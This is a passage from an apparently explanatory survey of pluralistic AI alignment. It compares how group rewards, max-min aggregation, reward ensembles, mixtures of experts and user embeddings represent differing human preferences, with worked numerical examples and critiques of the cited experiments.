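Here φ stands for the parameters of the shared reward and φᵤ for those of group u's own reward. The group's share of the population is ηᵤ, ε measures how distinctive its choices are, and D is an upper limit on the size of the numerical features that describe an answer. A second theorem extends the bound to the finished language model. It shows that the reward a group loses by getting the shared model instead of one trained for it alone is at least a positive constant times ε(1 − ηᵤ).

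Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result. It shows that one reward cannot serve every group perfectly when the groups differ, but the guaranteed loss may be tiny. That loss also depends little on the size of a minority, since 1 − ηᵤ is 0.8 for a group of 20% and 0.99 for a group of 1%.

Chakraborty and colleagues trained single reward models on choices from two simulated groups of users. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, the model predicted 72% of the first group's choices but only 42% of the second's, which is worse than random guessing.

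### Serving the worst-off group

Once each group has a reward model, the developer can train a separate language model for each group and give users the one for theirs. Chakraborty and colleagues instead want a single language model for everybody, so they need a rule for combining the rewards. They take one from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, and maximize the score of whichever group does worst:

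maximize over π: minᵤ E[rᵤ(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. At each training step, the system finds the group with the lowest average score and adjusts the language model to raise that score. Grouping users this way protects them from neglect but does not personalize the model, because every user gets the same one.

The first test used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. In the simulated population, 80% wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced very positive but long reviews, whereas the worst-off rule produced positive, short ones. This was an easy case because a short positive review satisfies both groups.

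The second test used a larger model, Tulu2-7B, and GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with those of the original model. Across three pairs of groups, models trained with the worst-off rule won 56% to 60% of comparisons by the minority's standards, while models trained on a single reward from a ten-to-one population won 45% to 46%. The majority did no worse under the new rule. This comparison overstates the rule's advantage, though, because its group rewards came from evenly split populations. Compared with a single reward trained on an even split, the gains for the same groups were 8, 2 and 3 percentage points. With only 50 test prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

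### Small groups and shared data

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) tested what happens when the worst-off group is also small. In their version of the film review task, the worst-off rule served the minority poorly until the minority made up about 20% of the data. The cause is the shortage of data rather than the rule itself. Each group's reward model learns only from that group's comparisons, and its error shrinks with the square root of their number. If a minority supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, its model's error bound is ten times as large as it would be if the model learned from all 10,000.

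Their remedy is to use all the data to fit a small set of traits that the groups share, and to model each group's reward as a weighted average of those traits. This is the same as blending prototypes, except that each set of weights belongs to a group instead of a person. The worst-off rule then works as before.

Mukherjee and colleagues derive an error bound that shrinks as the whole dataset grows, regardless of the group's size. The bound cannot be right for very small groups, because a group with no comparisons would get the same guarantee even though the data would contain no information about its weights. Sharing across groups can reduce how much a model must learn from a minority's own comparisons, but the model still needs some of them.

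The experiments support the more modest claim. In the new film review task, everyone liked short reviews and the minority also wanted positive ones. In a second task, on school mathematics, everyone valued correct answers, but the majority wanted brief solutions and the minority wanted detailed steps. The table gives the minority's average score.

| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, separate rewards | Reviews, shared traits | Mathematics, separate rewards | Mathematics, shared traits |
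|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Training on the true rewards gave 0.808 for reviews and 0.415 for mathematics. Sharing helped minorities of every size in the reviews task. In mathematics, it helped minorities of up to 10% and hurt larger ones, probably because a group with enough data of its own gains little from other people's data, which may distort its reward. The exact crossover is uncertain because separate rewards did worse at 5% than at 1%, which suggests a lot of chance variation. The groups also had a taste in common in both tasks, so neither task tested sharing between groups without one.

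### Guarantees for groups and for shared representations

A model can also have separate weights for each user instead of each group. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyzes both options, using a representation shared by all users that turns each answer into k numbers. In the first, each user has their own k weights. In the second, users are divided into K groups, and each group has one set of weights.

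A shared representation can greatly reduce the number of weights to fit. Suppose a language model represents each answer as 4,096 numbers and there are 1,000 users. Fitting each user separately takes about 4.1 million weights. If a shared step first reduces the 4,096 numbers to 10, that step takes 40,960 weights and each user needs only 10 more, for a total of 50,960.

The guarantees limit how much reward users lose compared with the best model for them. With N users, m comparisons from each, and constants and logarithms left out, they are:

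loss for each user with a shared representation ≤ (kc/(Nm) + k/m)^(1/2)

average loss with groups ≤ (kK/m + kc/(Nm) + b²)^(1/4).

The term with c is the error from learning the shared representation, which every user's comparisons help reduce. The term k/m is the error from learning one user's weights, which only that user's comparisons can reduce. In the second formula, b measures how much users differ from the rest of their group. Adding groups lowers b but raises kK/m.

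Halving the first bound takes four times as many comparisons from each user. Halving the second, the bound for groups, takes sixteen times as many, and b doesn't shrink with more data at all. But both are upper limits, and a looser limit needn't mean a worse method. Park and colleagues attribute the slower rate mainly to their proof, which has to cover every possible assignment of users to groups. The term kK/m also doesn't include the number of people in a group, although pooling their data is the main reason to use groups.

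Park and colleagues' own experiment couldn't settle the question. It used five people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, with 5,373 training comparisons from each, though few users of an assistant will ever provide thousands. Both methods predicted the five people's choices better than a single reward model did, and the difference was statistically significant for the larger of the two language models.

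### Why sparse data favors groups

Suppose again that users are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1, where a user's position is their probability of answering yes. The average of a user's m answers estimates that position with a mean squared error of 1/(6m). If the system knows which of K equal groups the user belongs to and uses the middle of that group as its estimate, the error is 1/(12K²), however many answers the user has given. The two errors are equal when m = 2K². Individual estimates therefore become more accurate than two groups after the 8 answers mentioned earlier, three groups after 18, and five groups after 50.

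When a user has given only a few answers, an estimate based on those answers alone is mostly noise. Using a group average instead reduces the noise but introduces some bias. As the user gives more answers, the individual estimate becomes less noisy, while the group average stays biased. Having more groups reduces that bias, but each group then has fewer members to learn from, and the system is more likely to put someone in the wrong one.

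Groups can also be built separately for each user. Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, start with one user and pool that user's data with data from people whose estimated preferences lie within a chosen distance. A larger distance adds data but also brings in people whose preferences really differ from the user's, and their error bound has a separate term for each effect. In their tests, the method's shortfall from the best possible choices was 61% smaller than with K-means, a standard clustering method, and the advantage was greatest when data were scarce. They also show that choosing the next question well can matter as much as pooling. If existing data barely cover one of d dimensions of preference, a comparison aimed at that dimension can be worth up to d ordinary ones.

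### A test with simulated users who are blends

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (July 2026) is a useful test because each user has individual preferences rather than a group's. The researchers simulated 30 users who judged the movements of four simulated walking robots. Each user cared about three qualities, such as energy efficiency, stability and a regular gait, with weights that added up to one, so the users were continuous blends of three prototypes. They labeled short clips as good or bad, 50 each for Hopper and Walker2d and 100 each for HalfCheetah and Ant.

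The method, called PREC, first trains a shared encoder on everyone's clips to predict how the robot's state will change. This step doesn't use the labels, so mistaken labels cannot affect the encoder. EM then sorts users into two, three or five groups and fits a reward model to each. Finally, the system trains one walking policy per group, and each user gets their group's policy.

The researchers compared PREC with one model for everybody, a separate model for each user, and two methods with user embeddings, including variational preference learning. They measured average satisfaction among all users and among the least satisfied 30%, as well as the geometric mean, which penalizes inequality. When the labels contained no errors, PREC with three or five groups beat every alternative on every measure and every robot. Its advantage largely persisted when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of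 the labels. They had adapted the embedding methods from language tasks and simplified them, which may have weakened them.

Finding the groups and fitting their rewards at the same time also worked better than doing one after the other. The tests used some populations whose preferences fell into two or three clusters and others whose preferences were more spread out. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how much closer users are to their own group than to the nearest other group. With two groups, PREC, which does both steps together, scored 0.64 and the best two-stage method scored 0.62. With five groups, the scores were 0.54 and 0.27, even though that two-stage method was given the three true qualities and PREC wasn't. A two-stage method must first estimate each person's preferences from 50 labels, and those estimates are too noisy to separate small groups.

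PREC departs from strict assignment only when it refits a group's reward model, giving members a weight of 1 and everyone else a weight of 0.05. On Walker2d, this "leak" raised satisfaction among the least satisfied 30% from 0.364 to 0.481, averaged over the runs with two, three and five groups. On the other three robots, the same measure rose by only 0.01 to 0.03.

The leak matters most for small groups. Among 30 users, outsiders supply about 5% of the total weight in a group of 15, 17% in a group of six, and 59% in a group of one. This stops a tiny group's reward model from overfitting a few labels, but a person with unusual preferences gets a model shaped mostly by other people. The leak is also cruder than mixed membership. Every outsider gets a weight of 0.05, whether they nearly joined the group or have nothing in common with it, and each user still ends up with one group's policy.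 The researchers compared the leak only with strict assignment, not with the weights that standard EM would use.

The best method depended on the amount of data, as the calculation above suggests. On Hopper, with 10 to 50 labels per user, groups did much better overall than individual models or a single shared one. With 500, individual models did best on average satisfaction and on the geometric mean. For the least satisfied users, though, the single shared model did as well as any other method, or nearly as well, when labels were few, and it fell behind only as the number of labels grew.

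Even with plenty of data, a developer might keep only a few groups because somebody has to check each group's model. The researchers mention powered exoskeletons, which American regulators treat as medical devices that need risk analysis and clinical evaluation. A developer could feasibly test five ways of walking, but perhaps not a separate one for every patient.

The results may not apply to people who use a chatbot. The simulated users differed in only two independent ways, since the third weight follows from the other two. A few groups cover such a population well, but with ten independent dimensions, five groups would capture far less of the variation. The users also applied one fixed formula to every clip and made random errors, whereas real people may change their standards from one request to the next. The researchers leave tests with real people to future work.

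### The choice of groups decides who is protected

The worst-off rule protects groups, so its result depends on how people are grouped. Suppose a population has three blocs, with 50%, 30% and 20% of the people. Policy a gives them average scores of 8, 9 and 1, and policy b gives each bloc an average of 5.

| Groups the rule uses | Lowest group average under a | Lowest group average under b | Choice |
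|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30% and 20% | 1 | 5 | b |
| 50%, and the other two merged | 5.8 | 5 | a |
| 30%, and the other two merged | 6 | 5 | a |
| 20%, and the other two merged | 1 | 5 | b |
| Everyone in one group | 6.9 | 5 | a |

When the last two blocs merge, their average under policy a is (0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 1)/0.5 = 5.8, which hides the smallest bloc's score of 1. The rule now picks the policy that this bloc would hate, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The rule protects the smallest bloc only when that bloc has a group to itself.

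Using as many groups as possible creates the opposite problem. Suppose 1% of the population, within the largest bloc, would score 0 under policy b. Because the rule ignores group size, it selects policy a again if they form a fourth group, and the 20% get their score of 1 so that the 1% avoid a 0.

EM groups people whose overall records of choices are similar, and a developer would usually choose K by how well the models predict new choices. So two blocs that agree on nearly everything may end up in the same group even if they disagree about the one issue on which policies a and b differ. A small bloc is especially likely to be merged into a larger group, because giving it a separate group improves the predictions for only a few people.

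The rule also needs scores that are comparable between groups, and people's choices alone aren't enough to make them comparable. Adding 5 to all of the smallest bloc's scores wouldn't change the model's predictions about its members. But the bloc would then score 6 under policy a and 10 under policy b, and the rule would pick a even with three separate groups. A developer can set a common zero point, for example by measuring gains over the starting model. A one-point gap may still mean different things in different groups, because people who choose more consistently get larger score gaps, whether or not they care more.

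Measuring the least satisfied individuals, as the PREC researchers did, gives a result that doesn't depend on how the groups are drawn. In the example, if everyone in a bloc has the same score, the lowest 30% of people average 3.3 under policy a and 5 under policy b, so b wins. Someone still has to choose the cutoff, and any cutoff above 47% would favor a. The method also requires an estimate of every person's satisfaction, which is hard to get from the sparse data that made groups attractive.

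### Reward ensembles without groups

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that nobody needs to be assigned to a group. They say that grouping people assumes each group has a stable outlook across contexts, whereas people's preferences depend heavily on context. Even people who match on every recorded trait can disagree sharply.

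Their alternative is an ensemble, a small set of reward functions with weights that add up to one. Each member of the ensemble votes for the answer it scores higher. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if the votes divide as people do. If 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, then members with 70% of the total weight should score A higher. Formally, an ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

E[(p̂ − p)²] ≤ ε,

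where p is the share of people who prefer the first answer, p̂ is the ensemble's share, and the average runs over prompts and pairs of answers. A person may side with one member on a question about work and with another on a question about family. The ensemble only has to get the totals right.

Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with every p known exactly. But an approximately calibrated ensemble can be small. Halpern and colleagues prove that a number of members proportional to 1/ε is enough. Roughly, the argument is that if you pick k people at random and use their reward functions, the mean squared error between their split and the population's is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 members, the typical error is therefore at most 10 percentage points.

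This number doesn't depend on the size of the population or on how many dimensions its values have. An ensemble avoids the rapid growth in the number of groups because it doesn't describe individuals. It can therefore reproduce a 70/30 split without identifying which users are in the 30%.

Another of their theorems shows that a developer can remove outliers, meaning reward functions that disagree with people far more often than the best available one does, and keep the ensemble fairly well calibrated. But an outlier can represent a minority. Suppose 90% of people agree on everything and 10% want the opposite every time. The best single reward disagrees with a random person 10% of the time, and the minority's reward does so 90% of the time. A limit of five times the best rate would remove the minority's reward. Average calibration would barely suffer, with the mean squared error rising only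 to 0.01, but the ensemble would no longer represent the people the worst-off rule exists to protect.

To build an ensemble, Halpern and colleagues train one reward model on the shares of annotators who preferred each answer. They train the next on the remaining errors, readjust the weights, and repeat. This method requires several people's votes on each comparison, but many preference datasets lack these votes or record only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues tested ensembles of up to eight members on four datasets that averaged 3.5 to 10 annotators per comparison. In one dataset, the votes came from scoring models rather than people.

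In many cases, ensembles of two to four reward models matched the annotators' splits better than any single reward model that picks one answer outright could, and gains faded at around six. That baseline is a fairly weak test of prediction, because a model that always picks the majority answer is off by 30 points on a pair split 70/30, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict 70% exactly. The ensemble's real advantage is in training language models. A language model that simply maximizes the Bradley–Terry score gives everyone the majority answer, whereas an ensemble leads to several language models, some of which give the minority answer.

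The system still needs a way to answer each user with these models, and Halpern and colleagues suggest three. It can show answers from all the models or merge them into one answer, pick a model at random according to the weights, or pick the model that best fits a preference the user has declared. Random choice keeps variety across many requests, but when users have firm preferences, it satisfies them less often than always giving the majority's answer. Matching a model to the user does better. It assigns users to models again, but less rigidly, because the system can choose again for each prompt.

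## How do mixtures of experts let one user draw on several value models?

A mixture of experts combines the outputs of several sub-models, called experts, using weights set by a router. In value learning, each expert is usually a reward model or an adapter, which is a small add-on that changes how a language model writes. A router can give one user a mix of 70% one expert and 30% another, whereas strict clustering gives the user a single group's model for everything. Some routers also change the weights from one prompt to the next.

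### Weights for users, prompts or both

A mixture of experts scores an answer by taking a weighted average of the experts' scores. A blend of prototypes is also a weighted average, but in a mixture of experts the weights need not be specific to a user. If they depend only on the user, each person's weights stay the same whether they ask about cooking or politics, and the weights describe that person's membership.

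If the weights depend only on the prompt, a cooking question gets the same weights whoever asks it. The combined score then depends only on the prompt and the answer, so it is the same for every user. Using several experts may make that score more accurate, but it still can't represent two people who disagree about which of two answers is better. The weights also can't be read as a person's membership, because they don't vary from person to person.

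If the weights depend on both the user and the question, they can represent the user from the earlier example, who judges work questions as P and family questions as Q. The router gives P a weight of 1 for work questions and 0 for family questions. Averaging these weights into one profile of the user would lose this pattern again.

*Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) covers several of these cases with one formula, in which the weights depend on the prompt or on a more general user context. Whether a router's weights can describe a user therefore depends on what the router takes as input.

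### PAL: weights for each user

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, tie the weights to the user. Their method builds on the ideal point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950. Each person has an ideal point in a space of possible answers and tends to prefer whichever answer lies closer to it. PAL makes each ideal point a weighted average of K prototypes that all users share:

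aᵤ = Σₖ wᵤₖ · pₖ.

In the fixed version, a user has the same ideal point for every prompt, and

P(A preferred to B) = h(‖f(x, B) − f(aᵤ)‖² − ‖f(x, A) − f(aᵤ)‖²).

Here f is a shared neural network that maps answers into a space where distance matches people's sense of similarity, and h is an increasing function such as the logistic. Suppose that answers differ only in how detailed they are and that the two prototypes sit at 0 and 4 on that scale. A user with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 has an ideal point of 1. The squared distance from that point is 1 for an answer at 0 and 4 for an answer at 3. The difference is 3, so with a logistic h the user picks the less detailed answer 95% of the time.

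The prompt-dependent version replaces each prototype point with a function gₖ of the prompt:

zᵤ(x) = Σₖ wᵤₖ · gₖ(x), and P(A preferred to B) = h(⟨f(A), zᵤ(x)⟩ − ⟨f(B), zᵤ(x)⟩).

The angle brackets measure how closely two directions agree. The user's weights still don't change with the prompt, but the prototypes do. One prototype might stand for brevity in work questions and detail in family questions. Someone who sides with P at work and with Q at home therefore needs a prototype that already has that pattern.

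To place a new user, the system freezes f and the prototypes and fits only the user's K weights. With two prototypes, that leaves one unknown number. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version, tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. After ten comparisons from each new user, PAL correctly predicted 91.6% of their choices, almost as many as for users in the training data (92.8%). A rival method with user embeddings predicted 91.0% for known users but 55.3% for new ones. The rival gives every new user the same generic embedding, so the gap between the methods on new users mostly reflects PAL's use of ten choices from each of them. The task was also easy, because one group in the dataset preferred longer summaries and another preferred shorter ones.

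Extra prototypes made almost no difference on workers' actual choices between Reddit summaries. The 2024 version reports accuracies of 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. The results for images were similar. When the researchers added color filters to pictures to create two groups with different tastes, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices and a single shared model 75.4%. But the original pictures came from Pick-a-Pic, where people disagreed on only 701 (5.6%) of the 12,487 training pairs that more than one person had labeled, which left little disagreement to model.

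Chen and colleagues blame the way researchers collect such data. Labelers often follow a written rubric, and the developers of the Reddit dataset kept only labelers who agreed with them often enough. The labels then reflect the rubric more than the labelers' own preferences. This is a good reason not to conclude from the flat results that people agree. PAL's clearest successes therefore come from populations whose differences the researchers created.

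### MiCRo: weights for each prompt

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, make the weights depend on the prompt in the first stage of training:

P(A preferred to B | x) = Σₖ wₖ(x) · σ(rₖ(x, A) − rₖ(x, B)).

Each rₖ is meant to represent the reward function of a hidden subpopulation. A small neural network sets the weights, and the system learns both the reward functions and this network from ordinary comparisons, with no record of who made them.

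To stop one expert from dominating, Shen and colleagues add the term α · Σₖ wₖ(x) · ln wₖ(x) to the training loss, with α = 0.5. With ten experts, this term is 0 when one expert has all the weight and −1.15 when they share it equally. Because training minimizes the loss, the term pushes the weights towards equality on every prompt, which works against the aim of sending different prompts to different experts.

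Their case for a mixture rests on a theorem about the prediction error of a single Bradley–Terry model:

loss ≥ H + 2ρK · E[Var(p̄₁, …, p̄_K)].

H is the loss that would remain even if the system knew which group had made each choice, ρ is the smallest share that any group has on any prompt, and p̄ₖ is the average probability that a member of group k picks the first answer. The second term doesn't shrink with more data or a larger model, so Shen and colleagues call the error irreducible.

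The printed formula is flawed because it averages each group's probability over pairs of answers before taking the variance. The set-up assumes that both answers come independently from the same language model, so every group picks the first answer half the time on average, and the variance is zero. Taking the variance separately for each pair fixes this, and the rest of the proof still works.

Suppose that two equally large groups, P and Q, pick A from a single pair 90% and 20% of the time, respectively. The variance is 0.35² = 0.1225, so the bound on the extra loss is 2 × 0.5 × 2 × 0.1225 = 0.245. The best single model predicts 55% for everyone, and its extra loss is 0.275, slightly above the bound.

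But MiCRo's first stage has the same problem. For a given prompt, it also predicts 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55% for everyone, because it has no information about the user. The proof applies to any prediction that ignores the group, whether it comes from one reward model or ten. The theorem therefore supports learning about the user, which routing by prompt alone doesn't do.

### One Hedge update

MiCRo's second stage adds information about what the user wants. It retrains only the router, with a method called Hedge that moves weight towards the experts that predicted a choice well:

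new wₖ = wₖ · exp(−Lₖ/τ) / Σⱼ wⱼ · exp(−Lⱼ/τ), with Lₖ = −ln pₖ.

Here pₖ is the probability that expert k gave to the user's actual choice, and the temperature τ controls the size of the step. Suppose the weights are 0.6 for P and 0.4 for Q, and the user picks A. P gave A a probability of 0.9, so its loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.105. Q gave A a probability of 0.2, so its loss is −ln 0.2 = 1.609. With τ = 1, the update multiplies each weight by its expert's probability, which gives 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so the new weights are 0.87 and 0.13. The update with τ = 1 is Bayes' rule, and it gives the same answer as the finite mixture earlier. With τ = 0.5, P's weight rises to 0.97.

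Shen and colleagues set τ to 0.001 or 0.0001, so each update in effect assigns a comparison to the expert that predicted it best. Even if two experts start with equal weights and predict the observed choice with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.59, a τ of 0.001 makes the first expert's updated weight about 20 million times the second's. The router is a network trained to match these updated weights, so it blends experts only when different experts best predict the choices on similar prompts.

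Each "user" in the tests is a quality or criterion, not a person. HelpSteer2 contains human ratings of answers on five qualities, such as correctness and verbosity. RPR pairs each comparison with criteria that can reverse the preference, such as scientific rigor or humor. The researchers wrote the criterion into the prompt and trained the router on 50 examples for each quality. Two people who stated the same criterion would get the same weights.

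| Method | HelpSteer2 | RPR | RPR, after training on preference-700K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 76.3% | 65.9% | 80.0% |
| Best member of an ensemble | 74.4% | 76.3% | 80.1% |
| Mixture with fixed weights | 76.0% | 78.4% | 79.0% |
| MiCRo | 78.3% | 82.2% | 81.1% |

The first two columns show accuracy after training on those same two datasets. The preference-700K dataset is a much larger general collection. MiCRo's lead over a single reward model on RPR falls from 16 points to 1 when both train on the larger collection. The test has only about 700 pairs, so a one-point lead could be due to chance. ArmoRM, a larger model trained on detailed ratings, scored 84.0% on RPR but 71.1% on HelpSteer2.

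Finding the right weights was harder than learning useful experts. On creativity, MiCRo's best expert predicted 90% of the preferences in RPR, but the router's blend predicted 63%, less than the single reward model's 68%. Tripling the number of examples raised the blend's accuracy to 67%.

### PrefMoE: experts for noisy labels

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a mixture of experts to handle conflicting labels in robotics. The labels came from a hundred crowd workers who compared recordings of simulated robots. The router weights the experts based on the recording, without any information about the worker. Robots trained on the learned reward averaged 84.3 on six movement tasks with four experts, compared with 77.4 with one. After the researchers flipped another 30% of the labels, the four-expert model kept 88% of its score, compared with 74% for the one-expert model. The advantage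 was negligible with labels from ten workers and grew as the pool of workers became more varied.

PrefMoE still gives each recording one score for everybody. It limits the damage that disagreement does to a shared reward, but it doesn't represent who disagrees. The four-expert model also has more parameters, which may explain part of the gain.

### PROPER: from the population to the individual

*PROPER* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) weights its experts, which are low-rank adapters, using both the user and the text. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-8 adapter learns two thin matrices with 65,536 numbers between them and adds their product to the original, instead of retraining all 16.8 million weights.

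Training has three stages. The first fits one adapter to everybody's data. The second freezes it and adds several group adapters and a router, so the group adapters only have to learn what the shared adapter missed. The third freezes those too and gives each user their own small adapter and a second router that reweights the group adapters. This resembles partial pooling because people with little data can borrow from others, which matters because the most active 10% of users supply 85% of the data.

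The router in the second stage is

w(u, x) = softmax(softmax(xM) + softmax(uN)).

The vector x represents the text, u is a learned user embedding, and M and N are learned matrices. Softmax turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. Each inner softmax produces values between 0 and 1, so the largest final weight is at most e² ≈ 7.4 times the smallest. With five experts, none can get more than 65% of the weight. PROPER therefore gives every user a blend of experts, even a user who belongs to only one group.

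Zhang and colleagues tested the method on LaMP, a set of personalization tasks, with 100 users and the language model Llama-2-7B. OPPU, the main competing method, gives each user an adapter without a group stage.

| Task and measure | Population stage | Group stage | Individual stage | OPPU, better of two versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie tags, accuracy | 59.3% | 70.1% | 74.7% | 61.3% |
| Citations, accuracy | 67.4% | 66.3% | 69.1% | 68.3% |
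| Product ratings, average error | 0.250 | 0.196 | 0.178 | 0.179 |
| News headlines, word overlap | 0.193 | 0.197 | 0.214 | 0.197 |
| Paper titles, word overlap | 0.491 | 0.490 | 0.488 | 0.519 |
| Tweets, word overlap | 0.528 | 0.533 | 0.543 | 0.539 |

The group stage helped a lot with movie tags and ratings but hardly at all with the other tasks. PROPER also beat OPPU on ratings among the 100 least active users, with an average error of 0.303 against 0.327. On citations, adding a summary of the user's profile to the prompt scored 75.6%, better than PROPER.

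The researchers ran ablations, removing one component at a time. When the group-stage router used only the text, without information about the user, accuracy on movie tags fell from 70.1% to 65.9%. Training the group and individual adapters together instead of one after the other lowered accuracy in the final stage by 2.4 points.

These tasks concern tastes and writing style more than values, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes preferences never change. Their evidence for distinct groups is also weak. They plot the expert weights, find five separate peaks, and infer that the experts have learned different group preferences. But the training loss includes a term that penalizes the router for giving different users similar weights, which would push the weights apart even if users' preferences formed a smooth continuum. The term does help on movie tags, where removing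 it lowered accuracy by 1.5 points.

### Collapsed and uniform routers

A router can end up sending every input to one expert. An expert that starts slightly better gets more weight and therefore more training, which improves it further. Yuan and colleagues saw this happen within 1,000 passes through the data when they removed the term that balances use of the experts.

In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) tested the problem more systematically on questions and answers from Reddit. They tried 27 combinations of three training terms. One term rewards concentrated weights for each prompt, another rewards balanced use of the experts overall, and the third rewards experts that judge differently. In all six combinations that rewarded concentration without balance, the model sent every prompt to a single expert.

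They also found the opposite failure in MiCRo. On a scale where 0 means that one expert has all the weight and 1 means that all experts share it equally, MiCRo's router scored 1.000. An ordinary mixture without the extra terms scored 0.996. The experts within each system also judged answers similarly, so each system came close to averaging several copies of one model. With all three extra terms, the score fell to 0.157 and the experts became distinct, but accuracy dropped by about two points.

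Distinct experts were easier to recombine. After training on preference-700K and adapting to 50 examples of each quality in RPR, the new version gained 25.8 points and MiCRo gained 9.4. For five simulated users, each a different blend of ten reward models, adaptation raised the new version's accuracy by 2.5 points and lowered MiCRo's by 0.9. Adapting a near-uniform router to a user may therefore make it less accurate.

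### Experts that follow topics instead of values

Different experts don't necessarily correspond to different values. Wang and colleagues used a language model to describe the 20 experts in their improved system. One handles competitive mathematics, another writes code, and three deal with harmful requests. No description mentions a value such as honesty or tradition, partly because both the router and the describing model saw only prompts. *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) cites several studies of language models with built-in experts, which similarly found that routing depended more on individual tokens and syntax than on subject matter.

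Topic experts can still help with personalization if people's standards differ between topics, but their weights are a poor guide to a person's outlook. When Wang and colleagues adapted their system to favor innovative answers, the expert for questions with "a factual error, logical fallacy, or absurd premise" gained the most weight. They consider such links plausible, but a user who asked for innovation might reasonably disagree on seeing that label.

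### When a blend suits nobody

Blending two sets of values also works only if the user who holds both accepts a compromise between them. Suppose prototype P scores a blunt answer 10, a gentle one 0 and a mixed one 6, while Q scores them 0, 10 and 6. For a user with equal weights, the blended scores are 5, 5 and 6, so the system writes the mixed answer. This suits someone who always wants some of each, but someone who wants bluntness at work and gentleness at home gets a 6 in both settings when a 10 was available. A router whose weights depend only on the user can't accommodate this kind of switching, though whether real people switch like this is an empirical question.

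None of these experiments directly tested whether a blend suits a user whose values conflict. PAL's simulations and Wang and colleagues' five simulated users model people whose preferences are blends, so averaging is correct by design. RPR contains conflicting criteria, but each test applies one at a time. PROPER uses real people's histories, but nobody asked those people whether a blend suited them when their values conflicted.

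### What the weights mean

Even when weights are tied to a user, PAL can recover the right ideal points and still leave the proportions arbitrary, unless something else fixes where the prototypes lie. In the example with prototypes at 0 and 4, a user with an ideal point of 1 has weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If training had put the first prototype at −2 instead, the same user would have weights of 0.5 and 0.5. All predictions would stay the same, but the user would be described as an even mix instead of "mostly the first type". A user at 0 would have a weight of two-thirds on the first prototype instead of 1.

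An expert with a large routing weight may still have little influence on the system's choice. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, point out that a routing weight shows which prompts an expert receives, but the expert's effect on a choice also depends on how differently it scores the two answers. An expert with a weight of 0.8 and a score gap of 0.1 contributes 0.08, while one with a weight of 0.2 and a gap of 2 contributes 0.4. When they ranked examples by the product of weight and gap and then removed the expert, the system's choice changed in only about 1% of the top-ranked cases on one dataset and 7% on another, because the remaining experts usually favored the same answer. They also decline to infer users' identities or attributes from the patterns the experts learn.

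## How do continuous user embeddings work, and how do they fail?

Researchers produce user embeddings in two main ways. In the low-rank approach, each user's reward is a weighted sum of a few basis rewards that all users share, and that user's weights are the embedding. In the variational approach, a neural network called an encoder maps some of the user's past choices to a probability distribution over embeddings. A second network then scores answers given an embedding.

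### Weighted sums of shared rewards

The version of LoRe described earlier lets a user's weights be any real numbers, but the original method in *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) requires them to be non-negative and sum to one, as in a blend of prototypes. Training fits the basis rewards and the existing users' weights together. For a new user, the system fits only the weights, as PAL does.

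*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) lets a user's weights be negative and sum to any total. A negative weight means that the user dislikes what the basis reward scores highly. The overall size of the weights also matters, because doubling them all keeps the ranking of answers the same but can raise the chance that the user chooses the higher-scoring of two answers from 73% to 88%. Membership shares have neither property, because they can't be negative and must sum to one.

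Suppose there are two basis rewards, one for detail and one for warmth, and a new user has made three choices.

| Choice | Chosen answer's lead in detail | Chosen answer's lead in warmth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

The system looks for the weights w₁ (detail) and w₂ (warmth) that maximize

ln σ(w₁) + ln σ(−w₂) + ln σ(w₁ + w₂) − 0.05 · (w₁² + w₂²).

The first three terms are the log-probabilities of the three choices, and the last is a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty there would be no best fit. Weights of 2 and −1 predict all three choices correctly, weights of 20 and −10 give those choices higher probabilities, and scaling the weights up further would always raise the probabilities again.

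The weights come out to about 2.5 for detail and −1.0 for warmth. If they had to be non-negative and sum to one, the best fit would be 1 for detail and 0 for warmth, and the system would treat the user as indifferent to warmth. LoRe could represent the user's dislike of warmth only if one of its basis rewards favored cold answers.

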